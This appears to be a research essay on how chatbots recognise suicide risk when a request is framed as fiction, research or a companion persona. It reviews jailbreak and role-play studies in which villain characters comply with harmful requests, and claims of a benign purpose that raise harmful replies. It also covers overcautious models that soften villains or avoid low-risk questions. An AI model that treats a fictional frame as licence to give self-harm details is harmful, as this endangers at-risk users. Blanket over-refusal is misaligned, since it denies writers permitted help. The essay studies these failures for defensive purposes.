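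The villain findings therefore apply most directly when someone asks a character for harmful information, such as methods of suicide. They also make it plausible that staying in a caring role could keep a model from responding to danger, but nobody has yet shown this in the reasoning traces of a companion product. A trace in which the model wrote "this person may be suicidal" and then gave reasons for continuing the romance would be much more direct evidence.

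Qin and colleagues tested single exchanges, so it is also uncertain whether their results hold in long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found that personas are fragile in extended interactions. A model that seems fully in character at first may behave quite differently after hundreds of messages, for better or worse.

### Teaching a model to refuse in character

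Qin and colleagues' training method, MD-Shield, uses examples that pair a reasoning trace with a reply. In the trace, the model first acknowledges that the character would want to comply, then checks whether the answer could cause real-world harm, and then rejects consistency with the role as a reason to go ahead. In the reply, it refuses in the character's voice. They trained Qwen3-8b on 180 such examples, mixed with harmless role-play to preserve its ordinary conversational ability.

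Compliance fell from 25.8% to 8.6% on new cases with characters the model had seen in training. It fell from 7.8% to 4.4% with 16 characters the model hadn't seen, a difference of only a few cases. The training also reduced compliance with jailbreaks from other collections, including a drop from 40.7% to 6.0% on one set of persuasive requests.

MD-Shield seems to do little harm to role-play. A judge scored each reply on whether it kept the character's voice, fitted the character's values and stayed in role while refusing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.95 to 0.98 with familiar characters and fell from 0.97 to 0.94 with new ones. STAR-1, a model with more general safety training, refused about as well as MD-Shield on an outside role-play test but scored only 0.43 for role-play, compared with 0.91 for MD-Shield. Another safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1, complied less often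 than MD-Shield on four of the five tests and was nearly as good at staying in character on two of them, so MD-Shield isn't always the better choice.

These scores come from replies to harmful requests, so they don't show whether ordinary storytelling got worse. They also vary a lot within the study (before any training, Qwen3-8b averaged 0.39 in the main role-play experiment), so differences of a few hundredths don't mean much.

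In *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) get a similar result without retraining, which matters for companies that build characters on somebody else's model. One model invents jailbreaks for a particular character, and another answers as that character. When an answer fails, the system turns the failure into written rules and improved examples, and later adds the relevant ones to the character's instructions. With Kimi-K2, the average refusal rate on two kinds of jailbreak rose from 62.5% to 78.3%, and the role-play score rose from 24.6 to 35.4. Most of the role-play gain came from the examples, while the invented jailbreaks contributed most to jailbreak resistance.

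In one example that Liao, Wan and colleagues count as safe and in character, a user asks the horror-film villain Freddy Krueger for a poison to use on an enemy. Krueger withholds it but mocks the user and recommends a more direct form of violence. This kind of safety can be narrow, because a reply that keeps the recipe from the user in this way would still be appalling if they had asked for a way to end their own life.

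### When the character should step aside

Even a kind refusal in character may not be enough for someone in crisis. Suppose a companion chatbot playing a ship's captain tells the user that no sailor of his will come to harm tonight. This is a warm way to decline to help with self-harm, but the user can't tell whether the chatbot is responding to what they said as real or as part of the story. The captain might also offer to keep watch until morning, which the chatbot can't do. If he mentions a helpline, it may sound like part of the scene.

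There is also a case for keeping the character's voice. The person may have told the captain something they have told nobody else, and a sudden block of official text could feel like being handed to a stranger. In the survey described earlier, people who had been close to suicide preferred a reply that acknowledged them before it showed crisis resources, and an abrupt change of voice could undo that acknowledgement.

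A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to stay warm but stop playing the role. It could say plainly that it is an AI, ask whether the user is talking about themselves, give a way to reach a real person, and carry on the conversation. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested gave even a referral in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots.

Developers would have to change their measures as well as their training. Qin and colleagues' scoring penalises a reply that steps out of the role to offer help, so a company that optimised for that score would train its companions to stay in character. None of these studies compared the alternatives on people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Researchers could start by showing people who have had suicidal thoughts in the past the same disclosure with three replies: one in character, one that steps out gently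 in the same tone, and one that switches to a standard crisis message. They could ask which reply the person would believe and which would make them more likely to contact someone.

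## Is recognising a harmful request the same as recognising a person at risk?

Experiments with jailbreaks and villains test whether a model recognises a harmful request. But someone can be in danger without making such a request, and someone who makes one may be perfectly safe. These invented examples show the four combinations:

| | The person is safe | The person is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should withhold the answer | A novelist asks for the exact details of a character's suicide | Someone who is planning suicide asks for the same details |
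| The request looks harmless | A student asks for help with an essay on grief in *Hamlet* | Someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts yesterday asks for a character's goodbye to her sister |

A detector of harmful requests separates the rows of this table, but protecting a person requires separating the columns. Even when it works as designed, it would flag the novelist, who is in no danger, and pass the goodbye, which contains nothing a chatbot should normally withhold.

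Making the detector more accurate wouldn't solve this. A contented novelist could ask for the same goodbye in the same words, so telling the two people apart requires yesterday's conversation. A chatbot with access to that conversation could use it, but a detector trained only on single requests hasn't learned to connect a request with what came before. Latent Guard, for example, would probably classify the request for a goodbye as harmless.

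Some safety researchers make a similar argument about chatbot tests in general. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) argues that existing tests mostly apply one standard to all users, even though a reply that is safe for most people could worsen suicidal tendencies in someone with depression. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives two examples of chatbot advice that scored 5 out of 7 for safety when judged for a generic user, but only 2 or 3 when judged against the actual user's circumstances. These two illustrations don't show how often scores would drop.

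### What a model picks up from a post about self-harm

A model could represent signs of personal risk separately from harmful requests. There is little direct evidence on this, but Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros provide some. They tested how well classifiers could separate posts about self-harm from other posts, using the hidden states of four small models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their measure was the chance that a classifier would score a random self-harm post above a random other post, where 0.5 is guessing. The best classifiers for each model scored 0.92 to 0.97 on one collection of posts, but only 0.70 to 0.82 on the other, X-Sensitive.

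Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap partly to figurative language in X-Sensitive. The classifiers mostly missed self-harm posts that used metaphor, referred to pop culture or had a legal or news context. Their false alarms were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis.

Those errors suggest that a classifier like this could make mistakes on fiction, which often contains metaphor and other people's crises. It could miss a user who describes their own despair as bad weather, and flag a novelist whose character states her despair plainly. The study did not test this, because it included no stories, research requests or role-play.

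The classifiers may also have learned to detect sensitive subjects in general rather than self-harm specifically. The comparison posts from X-Sensitive contained none of that collection's six kinds of sensitive content, which include drugs and profanity, so a classifier could do fairly well without distinguishing self-harm from the other kinds. The labels also describe a post's content, and nobody knows which of the writers were in danger.

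A model may also have no single "person at risk" direction. Of the four models, Gemma-3-4B had the most accurate classifier on X-Sensitive, but its self-harm posts and other posts were the least separated along a single direction, relative to their spread. The information was probably distributed over many directions. In all four models, the self-harm direction also changed a great deal between the early and late layers, so a direction measured in one layer may be a poor guide to the direction in another.

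### Telling the model that someone may be suicidal

Goel and colleagues tested whether recognising the risk is enough by doing some of the recognising for eight models. They used 1,504 posts from the Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a self-harm detection collection and 243 self-harm posts from X-Sensitive. Each model answered the posts under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing signs of risk in it, with a protocol developed with clinicians, and with both.

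One automated judge decided whether each reply engaged with the person. Another checked it for 29 possible problems, grouped as inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. A single problem was enough to flag a reply. These are the percentages of flagged replies to the Reddit posts:

| Model | Post alone | With labels | With protocol | With both |
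|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The labels made refusals rarer in the models that refused most. With the labels, the share of Reddit posts that Llama failed to engage with fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But the flagged share rose significantly in four of the eight models (GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini, Llama and Gemma) and fell significantly in none.

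Most of the increase came from inattention, which is odd because the labels pointed to the distress that the replies failed to address. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. It included an instruction not to mention the labels explicitly, which a model could have followed by avoiding the subject of suicide. For the Reddit posts, the labels were also a list of themes such as loneliness and self-hate, offered as context that might be wrong, which is a weaker hint than a plain statement that the writer is suicidal.

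Results were mixed in the other two collections, where the label said that human annotators had found self-harm in the post. On X-Sensitive, the share of Qwen's responses that were flagged fell from 15.7% to 3.7%, while Gemma's rose from 24.3% to 67.4%. Gemma's responses became more attentive but contained far more inaccurate information, a category in which Goel and colleagues found irrelevant or unreliable support resources. So labelling the risk can help, but it makes some models' responses worse without instructions on how to respond.

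#### What the protocol added

The protocol set out three levels of concern and what to do at each. At the highest level, the model had to begin by saying it was concerned the person might be in crisis. Without labels, the model had to choose the level itself, but the protocol still significantly lowered the flagged share in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three collections).

Both exceptions were on X-Sensitive, and Gemini's is the more informative. Its flagged share barely moved with the protocol alone, from 16.9% to 16.5%, but fell to 2.1% when the researchers also supplied the label, which set the level of concern. The most likely explanation is that Gemini underestimated the risk in some of these posts and followed the instructions for the lowest level, under which a model shouldn't raise suicide unless the post calls for it. In that case, the instructions were good but Gemini failed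 to recognise the risk. A fictional frame could cause the same problem, because a protocol that depends on the model's own assessment will fail if the model classifies the conversation as only a story.

The experiments on refusal also suggest that the protocol does more than make models willing to talk. Suppressing the refusal direction raised the share of flagged replies in five of six comparisons and left it at 21.7% in the sixth. Goel and colleagues didn't test those shares for significance, but the average number of problems per reply rose significantly in the same five. In Phi-4-mini, they then kept the protocol but undid the shift it had caused along the refusal direction. Failures to engage with the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the flagged share was only 3.7%, compared with 44.7% without the protocol, so the protocol must have improved the replies in some way that this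 direction doesn't capture. The result was less clear in Llama, where shifts in a random direction often had similar effects.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because a protocol that tells a model to name the danger will reduce flags for failing to notice it. At the highest level, the protocol also limited replies to about 150 words and ruled out general advice, which left less room for errors. Someone in distress might find such a reply caring or curt, and the automated judging, all done by GPT-5-nano, can't determine which.

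Goel and colleagues also tested only single posts by people writing about themselves. They included no fiction, such as a novelist's draft, so the protocol's rate of false alarms on fiction is unknown. They didn't test whether it could detect a change over several weeks either.

### Good at naming the danger, poor at answering it

*Between Help and Harm* shows a similar gap in models given no special instructions. When three models sorted 206 messages into types of crisis, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human experts most, and slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. Yet when five models replied to about 2,000 other messages, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average score, 4.55 on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). It averaged 3.67 on messages about suicidal thoughts.

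GPT-4o-mini also scored the replies, including its own, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its low score. It typically failed by giving a formulaic apology and then advising the person to see a professional. Grok 4 Fast had a better average score, but 17.5% of its replies to messages about self-harm were rated harmful, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini, so a better average doesn't rule out more frequent serious failures.

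All five models had trouble with people who asked for information without stating their distress. According to *Between Help and Harm*, the models tended to answer such questions neutrally, or even with instructions. The paper's claim that they could still label the same messages as signs of a crisis goes a little beyond the evidence, because only GPT-4o-mini labelled the main set of messages and the study never tested whether Grok or DeepSeek could label any. The labelling prompt also included an instruction to look for a crisis, along with definitions and examples, which a model does not get in an ordinary chat.

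As a conversation continues, a model can become more likely to recognise risk but less likely to engage with the person. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor per message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b. The odds that a reply named the risk rose by 62% about every two turns. But after a disclosure of past self-injury, the model was only 16% as likely to invite more conversation on the seventh turn as on the first. The study had no equally long conversation without disclosures for comparison, so length alone might have caused some of this decline.

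Current chatbots seem less likely to withdraw, but they have other problems. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, and in 99.7% of cases it did so in its first reply. After the user had declined, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies.

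The chatbots differed in how long they kept suggesting other people the user could turn to. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. The chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one stopped earlier.

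It isn't obvious which behaviour is better. Repeating a hotline number ten times may annoy someone into leaving. The four Claude models rarely mentioned outside help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. A counsellor would probably ask what was putting the person off getting help, but only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help did so.

### Does an earlier disclosure still count after the frame changes?

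In the bottom-right cell of the table, a good reply depends on what the user said the day before. *Jailbreaking LLMs in Suicide and Self-Harm Contexts* (Schoene and Canca, 2025) found that many models failed to take a user's earlier disclosure into account once the framing changed.

Newer models do much better on the same test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test's two conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide, 100 times per model. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, all gave safe replies almost 100% of the time. Four of the study's six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had an interest in how Ash compared. That interest is less likely to explain the near-perfect scores of Ash's competitors.

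The repeated runs make a lucky result unlikely, but they can't show that the models' replies depended on the disclosure. Stamatis and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if it gave enough information to answer a question about self-harm or suicide. A model that would refuse to answer that question for anyone would pass without connecting it to anything the user said earlier. Developers could also have trained their models on these two conversations, or close copies, since the original study came out in July 2025.

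Another test in *Beyond Simulations* suggests that framing can still increase harmful replies from some of these models. The test used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, followed by a short message claiming an ordinary purpose for the request. After the claim, the share of harmful replies rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, from 12.5% to 29.6% for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.4% to 10.0% for Ash. It fell from 29.0% to 23.0% for GPT-5.2. The test involved no personal disclosure, so it shows how a frame can affect replies to a request, but not whether it makes a model disregard what a user has disclosed.

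Ash's rates may also be low partly because it treats almost everyone as a person at risk. It directly answered only 5.25% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had put in the lowest risk group, while the three GPT-5 models directly answered all of them. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash could be avoiding questions indiscriminately. A chatbot that does this protects the people on the right of the table partly by being less useful to those on the left.

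The best example of a model using earlier context comes from a real conversation with Ash. A user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. Later the user mentioned only the shapes and colours. The separate safety classifier didn't flag the message, but the model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. This is one anecdote from the company's own staff, chosen from 20,000 conversations, but it shows that a model can connect a harmless-looking message with an earlier explanation.

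#### A change of subject

Nepal and colleagues tested more broadly whether a disclosure has a lasting effect. After the refusals, their simulated user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. In 53.6% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help again at some point. The rate ranged from 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The odds of a renewed recommendation were about ten times as high when the user had expressed an intention to act as when they had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The lines about history were the same in both cases, so the earlier disclosure must have affected the later replies.

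The user had asked to drop the subject, so a chatbot that didn't return to it may still have retained the disclosure. A renewed recommendation doesn't prove close attention either. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always made one, but it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Medieval history is also an easier case than fiction, because it gives the model no reason to reinterpret what the user said earlier. When a user turns to a story, the earlier message may seem to have been part of it.

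#### Companion characters over several turns

Single-message tests miss many failures in role-play. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play companion characters in conversations with simulated users. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations contained the harmful behaviour the researchers were looking for, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. In 83.6% of the seven-turn conversations that contained it, the first harmful reply came after the opening turn. A test that stopped after one reply, as Goel and colleagues' did, would have missed those failures.

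Self-harm was only one of 13 categories in *CompanionSafe*, which also included manipulation and infidelity, and the simulated users had instructions to pressure the character. The overall rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a companion would fail someone in distress.

No published study seems to have compared how well a model recognises suicide risk under a stated fictional frame and when the same disclosure is made plainly. Liao and colleagues' comparison of companion apps and general-purpose chatbots comes closest, because it scored recognition separately from behaviour. Its recognition and behaviour figures together imply that each of the three Character.AI personas both fully recognised the risk and showed five or more harmful behaviours in at least three in ten of its conversations about suicidal thoughts.

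The definition of full recognition was fairly generous, however. The chatbot's replies had to match the seriousness of the disclosure in only 60% of the turns that showed risk, as long as it missed none of the most serious ones. Some of the harm could have come in the other turns. The simulated users were also speaking about themselves, and none claimed to be writing a story.

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting Nepal and colleagues' script. After the disclosure, the user would ask for a character's goodbye instead of talking about history. A second group of conversations would contain the same request without the disclosure. If the replies were the same in both groups, the model wasn't using the disclosure. If the model asked users only in the first group whether the goodbye was really about them, it was using the disclosure when it responded to the fictional request. Asking the model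 about the user's safety in a separate copy of each conversation would help show whether a model that hadn't asked the user had missed the risk, or had recognised it and written the goodbye anyway.

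## When should a chatbot believe that it is fiction or research?

A chatbot that can connect a new request with an earlier disclosure still has to decide how much weight to give the user's explanation. Even a true explanation doesn't show that the person is safe, because a novelist can be suicidal too. It therefore makes sense to treat the explanation as strong or weak evidence about the person, which other evidence can outweigh.

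### How much an earlier disclosure adds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for help with fiction about suicide, and 2% of them (200) are at risk. Of those 200, 60% (120) have already told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Another 98 people, 1% of the remaining 9,800, have also done so, perhaps because they described a bad period from years ago. That makes 218 people with an earlier disclosure, of whom 120 are at risk. A disclosure therefore raises the chance that someone is at risk from 2% to about 55%.

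The general formula uses *p* for the share of people at risk, *d* for the share of them who have disclosed, and *f* for the share of everyone else who has:

**risk after a disclosure = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here that is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.0098), or 0.55. The result depends heavily on the ratio of *d* to *f*. Disclosures are 60 times as common among people at risk as among others, so a disclosure multiplies the odds of risk by 60, from 1:49 to 60:49.

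Only 80 (0.8%) of the 9,782 people who have disclosed nothing are at risk, but they make up 40% of everyone at risk. A chatbot that relied only on earlier disclosures would miss them.

This table changes one invented number at a time:

| Change to the example | Risk after a disclosure | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% of people are at risk, not 2% | 23% | 0.2% |
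| 10% of people are at risk | 87% | 4.3% |
| 20% of people at risk have disclosed, not 60% | 29% | 1.6% |
| 5% of the others have disclosed, not 1% | 20% | 0.9% |

The results depend heavily on the people who are not at risk. There are so many of them that raising their disclosure rate from 1% to 5%, as in the last row, adds almost 400 disclosures. The true rate could well be higher than 1%, because people who write about suicide have sometimes been close to it themselves, and because software that records signs of danger can misread figures of speech. A useful record would therefore distinguish between a user who had suicidal thoughts at university and a user who said last night that they meant to act. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact inputs, since a disclosure raises the estimated probability of risk at least eightfold in every row.

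The disclosure also has to be in the text the model processes. OpenAI noted in its 2025 Model Spec that a ChatGPT conversation can become too long for the model to process in full. ChatGPT then drops part of it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what is missing.

### Why a frame loses value as evidence

A stated purpose is informative only if people who have that purpose state it more often than people who don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a question about suicide that could be for a story, and that 200 of them are at risk. If 640 of the other 800 say they are writing fiction, but only 10 of the people at risk do, then 10 of the 650 who mention fiction are at risk, or about 1.5%. That is far below the original 20%, so the chatbot would be right to treat the statement as evidence of lower risk.

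Suppose people learn that the chatbot answers more freely when they mention a story. If 120 of the people at risk start doing so, the risk among everyone who mentions fiction rises to 120 in 760, or 16%. If 160 do, it rises to 160 in 800, or 20%, and mentioning fiction no longer helps the chatbot judge who is at risk. The chatbot then has less reason to be reassured when novelists mention fiction, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

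A company can discourage users from falsely claiming to write fiction by making the chatbot's answers depend less on that claim. If the chatbot withholds the same details whether or not the user mentions a story, nobody can get those details by inventing one. Most users who mention a story will then really have one, so the chatbot can still use the claim for other decisions, such as what tone to take.

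When the chatbot itself suggests that a request is for fiction or research, as ChatGPT allegedly did in the Raine case, the user's agreement is almost no evidence of their actual purpose. A novelist and a person in danger have the same reason to accept a suggestion that comes with an offer of more help. If 20% of users are in danger and 80% of both groups accept, 20% of those who accept are in danger. Asking an open question about what the user is working on would be more informative. Someone with a half-finished novel can usually describe the narrator and the scene's purpose in the story, although a user without one could now have another chatbot invent those details in seconds.

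Users can also learn to hide that they are at risk. If a single honest message makes the chatbot stiff and unhelpful for weeks, fewer people at risk will send one. In the table, when the share of at-risk users who disclose falls from 60% to 20%, the risk among people who have said nothing doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%. A company that uses disclosures as evidence therefore has a practical reason as well as a humane one to respond to them well.

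### Why frames deserve some trust

People can have good reasons to ask a chatbot to write about suicide. Literature has long dealt with the subject, and some bereaved readers look for books that treat it seriously. Someone who trains crisis-line volunteers needs practice dialogues with realistic callers. A public-health student may need to explain why a prevention policy worked.

A story can also help someone talk about their own distress indirectly. A teenager who can't say that she wants to die may be able to say it about a girl in a story and see how the listener reacts. Child therapists use play and storytelling partly to give children this kind of distance. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the story, it may close off the only way she has found to raise the subject. But it may miss that she is talking about herself if it discusses only the story.

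Some of the chatbot studies described so far show that chatbots can overlook indirect disclosures, but none measures how many requests for fiction contain one. Researchers could ask people who have had suicidal thoughts whether they ever wrote or talked about those thoughts through a fictional character, and whether they had already told anyone directly. Asking a group of fiction writers about their current state of mind would help replace the invented 2% with a real estimate.

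Without such figures, it is easy to read too much into a story that resembles the user's life, because writers often borrow from their own lives. Suppose the stories of 30% of writers at risk and 10% of other writers closely resemble their lives. A resemblance would then triple the odds that the writer is at risk, but for someone who had disclosed nothing, the chance would only rise from 0.8% to about 2.4%. That might justify a gentle question, but it would not justify treating the draft as a confession.

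### What too much caution costs

A cautious model can spoil a story without refusing to write it. It might give a despairing narrator a burst of hope in the second paragraph, or make every character speak like a counsellor. Some evidence points to a similar problem with villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models from 2025 play 800 literary characters, divided equally between moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Judge models gave a penalty of 1 to 5 points for each place where a portrayal didn't fit the character's traits. Scores started at 5, fell with the penalties and rose slightly for longer dialogues.

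The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Negative traits such as manipulativeness and deceit received the largest penalties. The models often replaced scheming with plain aggression. In one scene, two devious rulers had a shouting match instead of trying to outwit each other, and one of them gave away the information she was supposed to use to her advantage.

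Yi and colleagues blame safety training, pointing out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were near the top of a general ranking of chatbots but only 10th and 16th at playing villains. But the two lowest scores came from Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which they don't single out as especially safety-trained. Scores also fell most between flawed characters and egoists, and only a little further for villains. That looks more like a general habit of being agreeable than a response to dangerous content. The researchers would have needed to compare the same models with and without safety training to separate these explanations.

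These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, whose models often complied with harmful requests when they played villains. A model can be too agreeable to write a convincing liar and still give out dangerous information when somebody asks the liar for it. Developers could therefore let characters be darker without letting the model give out more dangerous information.

A suicidal character isn't a villain, so the loss of quality in fiction about suicide could be larger or smaller than the loss for villains. Anthropic's very low refusal rate for benign requests doesn't settle this, because refusal counts miss scenes that the model has softened until they are useless. A better test would use real writers' requests and ask readers who have experienced suicidal thoughts whether the characters were believable.

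### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's plainest statement on fiction is in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), which its chief executive published in September 2025. He wrote that the model should not give suicide instructions by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. This rule is sensible for most fiction because it separates the event in the story from instructions for carrying it out. It doesn't specify how much detail a story may contain, or what the model should do if the adult has also disclosed suicidal thoughts.

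The rule for teenagers was much stricter. Altman said OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them "even in a creative writing setting", and would give users the under-18 version if it was unsure of their age. The newspaper commentary *A Bad Reason for ChatGPT to Talk About Suicide* also rejects fiction as a reason to discuss suicide with adults. It doubts that age restrictions will work, given the record of similar efforts on social media.

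A complete ban for teenagers would rule out help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, as well as the story that a frightened teenager might use to test how a listener reacts. OpenAI's wording three months later was less absolute. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards that guide the model to "take extra care" with suicide and self-harm, and says teenagers should get stronger protections and encouragement to seek offline support. It doesn't repeat the ban on creative writing.

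CDO Magazine reports that some limits for teenagers apply even when the user calls the prompt "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". The clearest examples in its report are romantic, sexual and violent role-play, so it is less certain how the limits apply to a poem about suicide.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that automatically includes users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this version, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for children. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in the tests, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. That figure covers several mental-health conditions and isn't specific to conversations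 about fiction. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot can enforce a limit on role-play and respond poorly to a young person in distress.

#### Rules on context

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec of October 2026 has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. Taken at face value, this supports using an earlier disclosure to interpret a later request for fiction.

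In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the basic hierarchy of instructions unchanged. According to his summary of the new material on context, the model should use a person's history where relevant, but shouldn't overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. Where possible, it should do this silently or naturally.

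Silently adjusting to what a user has said works better for a preference for short answers than for a disclosure about suicide. If a model makes a suicidal character more cheerful because of something the user said last week, without telling them, it weakens the scene and doesn't help a user who is at risk. OpenAI gives better guidance in another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, where it warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. By that reasoning, a model that suspects a story is about the user should ask them.

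These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models may not always follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and the 2025 version of the Model Spec carried the same warning.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying, so Claude can speak as a character without breaking its commitment to honesty. When Claude can't check a claim, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would work best across that group. This is close to the reasoning in the example of 10,000 people. It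 also means that an earlier disclosure should change the response, because it changes who might plausibly be sending the message.

### Helping with the story and asking about the writer

A chatbot can help with the story while leaving out details of method and asking the writer how they are. This is a middle course between accepting the frame completely and refusing to help. Whether it is better depends on how likely the writer is to be at risk and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

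Suppose that asking a safe writer how they are causes 1 unit of annoyance, while asking someone at risk brings 100 units of benefit. These values are also invented. If *p* is the chance that the person is at risk, asking is worthwhile when *p* × 100 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1, that is, when *p* is above about 1%. In the original example, that chance is 0.8% for a user with no disclosure, just below the threshold, and 55% for a user with one.

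Refusing to help with the story does a safe writer much more harm, say 20 units. It also probably does less good for someone at risk, since it may end a conversation they needed. If that benefit is only 10 units, refusing is justified only when the risk is above 67%, so even an earlier disclosure wouldn't justify it in this example. Someone who thought refusing helped as much as a caring question would set the threshold at about 17% and reach the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is then partly about whether refusing protects anyone, which researchers could test.

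The chatbot can leave out details of the suicide method whatever the level of risk, because omitting them seldom harms a story. A scene can show the silence in a house afterwards, or a friend rereading an ordinary text message, without explaining how the character died.

The same approach suits most research requests. A student can usually discuss causes, trends and the effects of prevention policies without instructions that someone could follow. Some specialists need technical details, and this approach makes the chatbot less useful to them. But a general-purpose chatbot usually can't confirm who they are, and they often have other sources, such as colleagues and professional libraries. A company could also check their professional role and serve them through separate accounts.

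Whether the chatbot should write first or ask first depends on the evidence that the user is at risk. If a user has given no sign of distress and wants a sad scene, the chatbot can write it and perhaps add a light question about how the work is affecting them. If the user disclosed suicidal thoughts yesterday and now wants a character's goodbye to her sister, the chatbot should ask first, because a fictional goodbye can serve as a real one even if it contains no detail of method. The chatbot could say that it remembers what they said, ask directly whether the goodbye is about them, and wait for an answer before writing anything.

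Studies of suicide screening have generally not found that asking about suicidal thoughts causes them or makes them worse. Those studies mostly involved clinicians or questionnaires, so the result may not apply fully to a chatbot. Even so, it gives companies less reason to keep a chatbot silent for fear that a direct question would put the idea of suicide into someone's head.

The user may answer that they are fine and only writing, which is only partly reassuring. In the original example, 120 people at risk and 98 others have made an earlier disclosure. If half of the people at risk and 95% of the others say they are fine, 60 of the 153 who say so are still at risk, or 39%. The chatbot should take the answer seriously without treating it as proof. It could work on other parts of the story, hold off on writing a goodbye message that the user could send as their own, and tell the user that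 they can talk about themselves at any point. It shouldn't repeat the question after every paragraph, because someone who isn't ready to answer may leave.

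## Can safeguards outside the conversation make up for the model?

A company can have a separate system check the conversation while the chatbot's model writes a scene. That system plays no character and can show a helpline on the screen whatever the model's character says next. If this safeguard works, it matters much less whether the model itself recognises the risk when a conversation is framed as fiction, research or a persona.

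A second system that monitors the conversation usually has only the same text as the model (a detector built from the model's hidden states would be an exception), so it too may have to judge whether the person means what they wrote. Detection also helps only if it leads to action, and the Raine family alleges that hundreds of flags led to none.

How sure a company must be that a user is sincere depends on how it responds. It can show a banner to everyone who mentions suicide without deciding whether the story is real. But it has to be fairly sure before it locks a conversation or alerts a parent, so the fictional, research or persona framing matters again for those responses.

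### Scoring a message or a whole conversation

In the simplest design, a classifier scores each message and triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. Fictional framing can cause both false alarms and missed risk, because a character's despairing speech may score high and a character's gentle goodbye may score low, whether or not the user is at risk. Lowering the threshold catches more understated messages from users at risk, but it also flags more harmless fiction.

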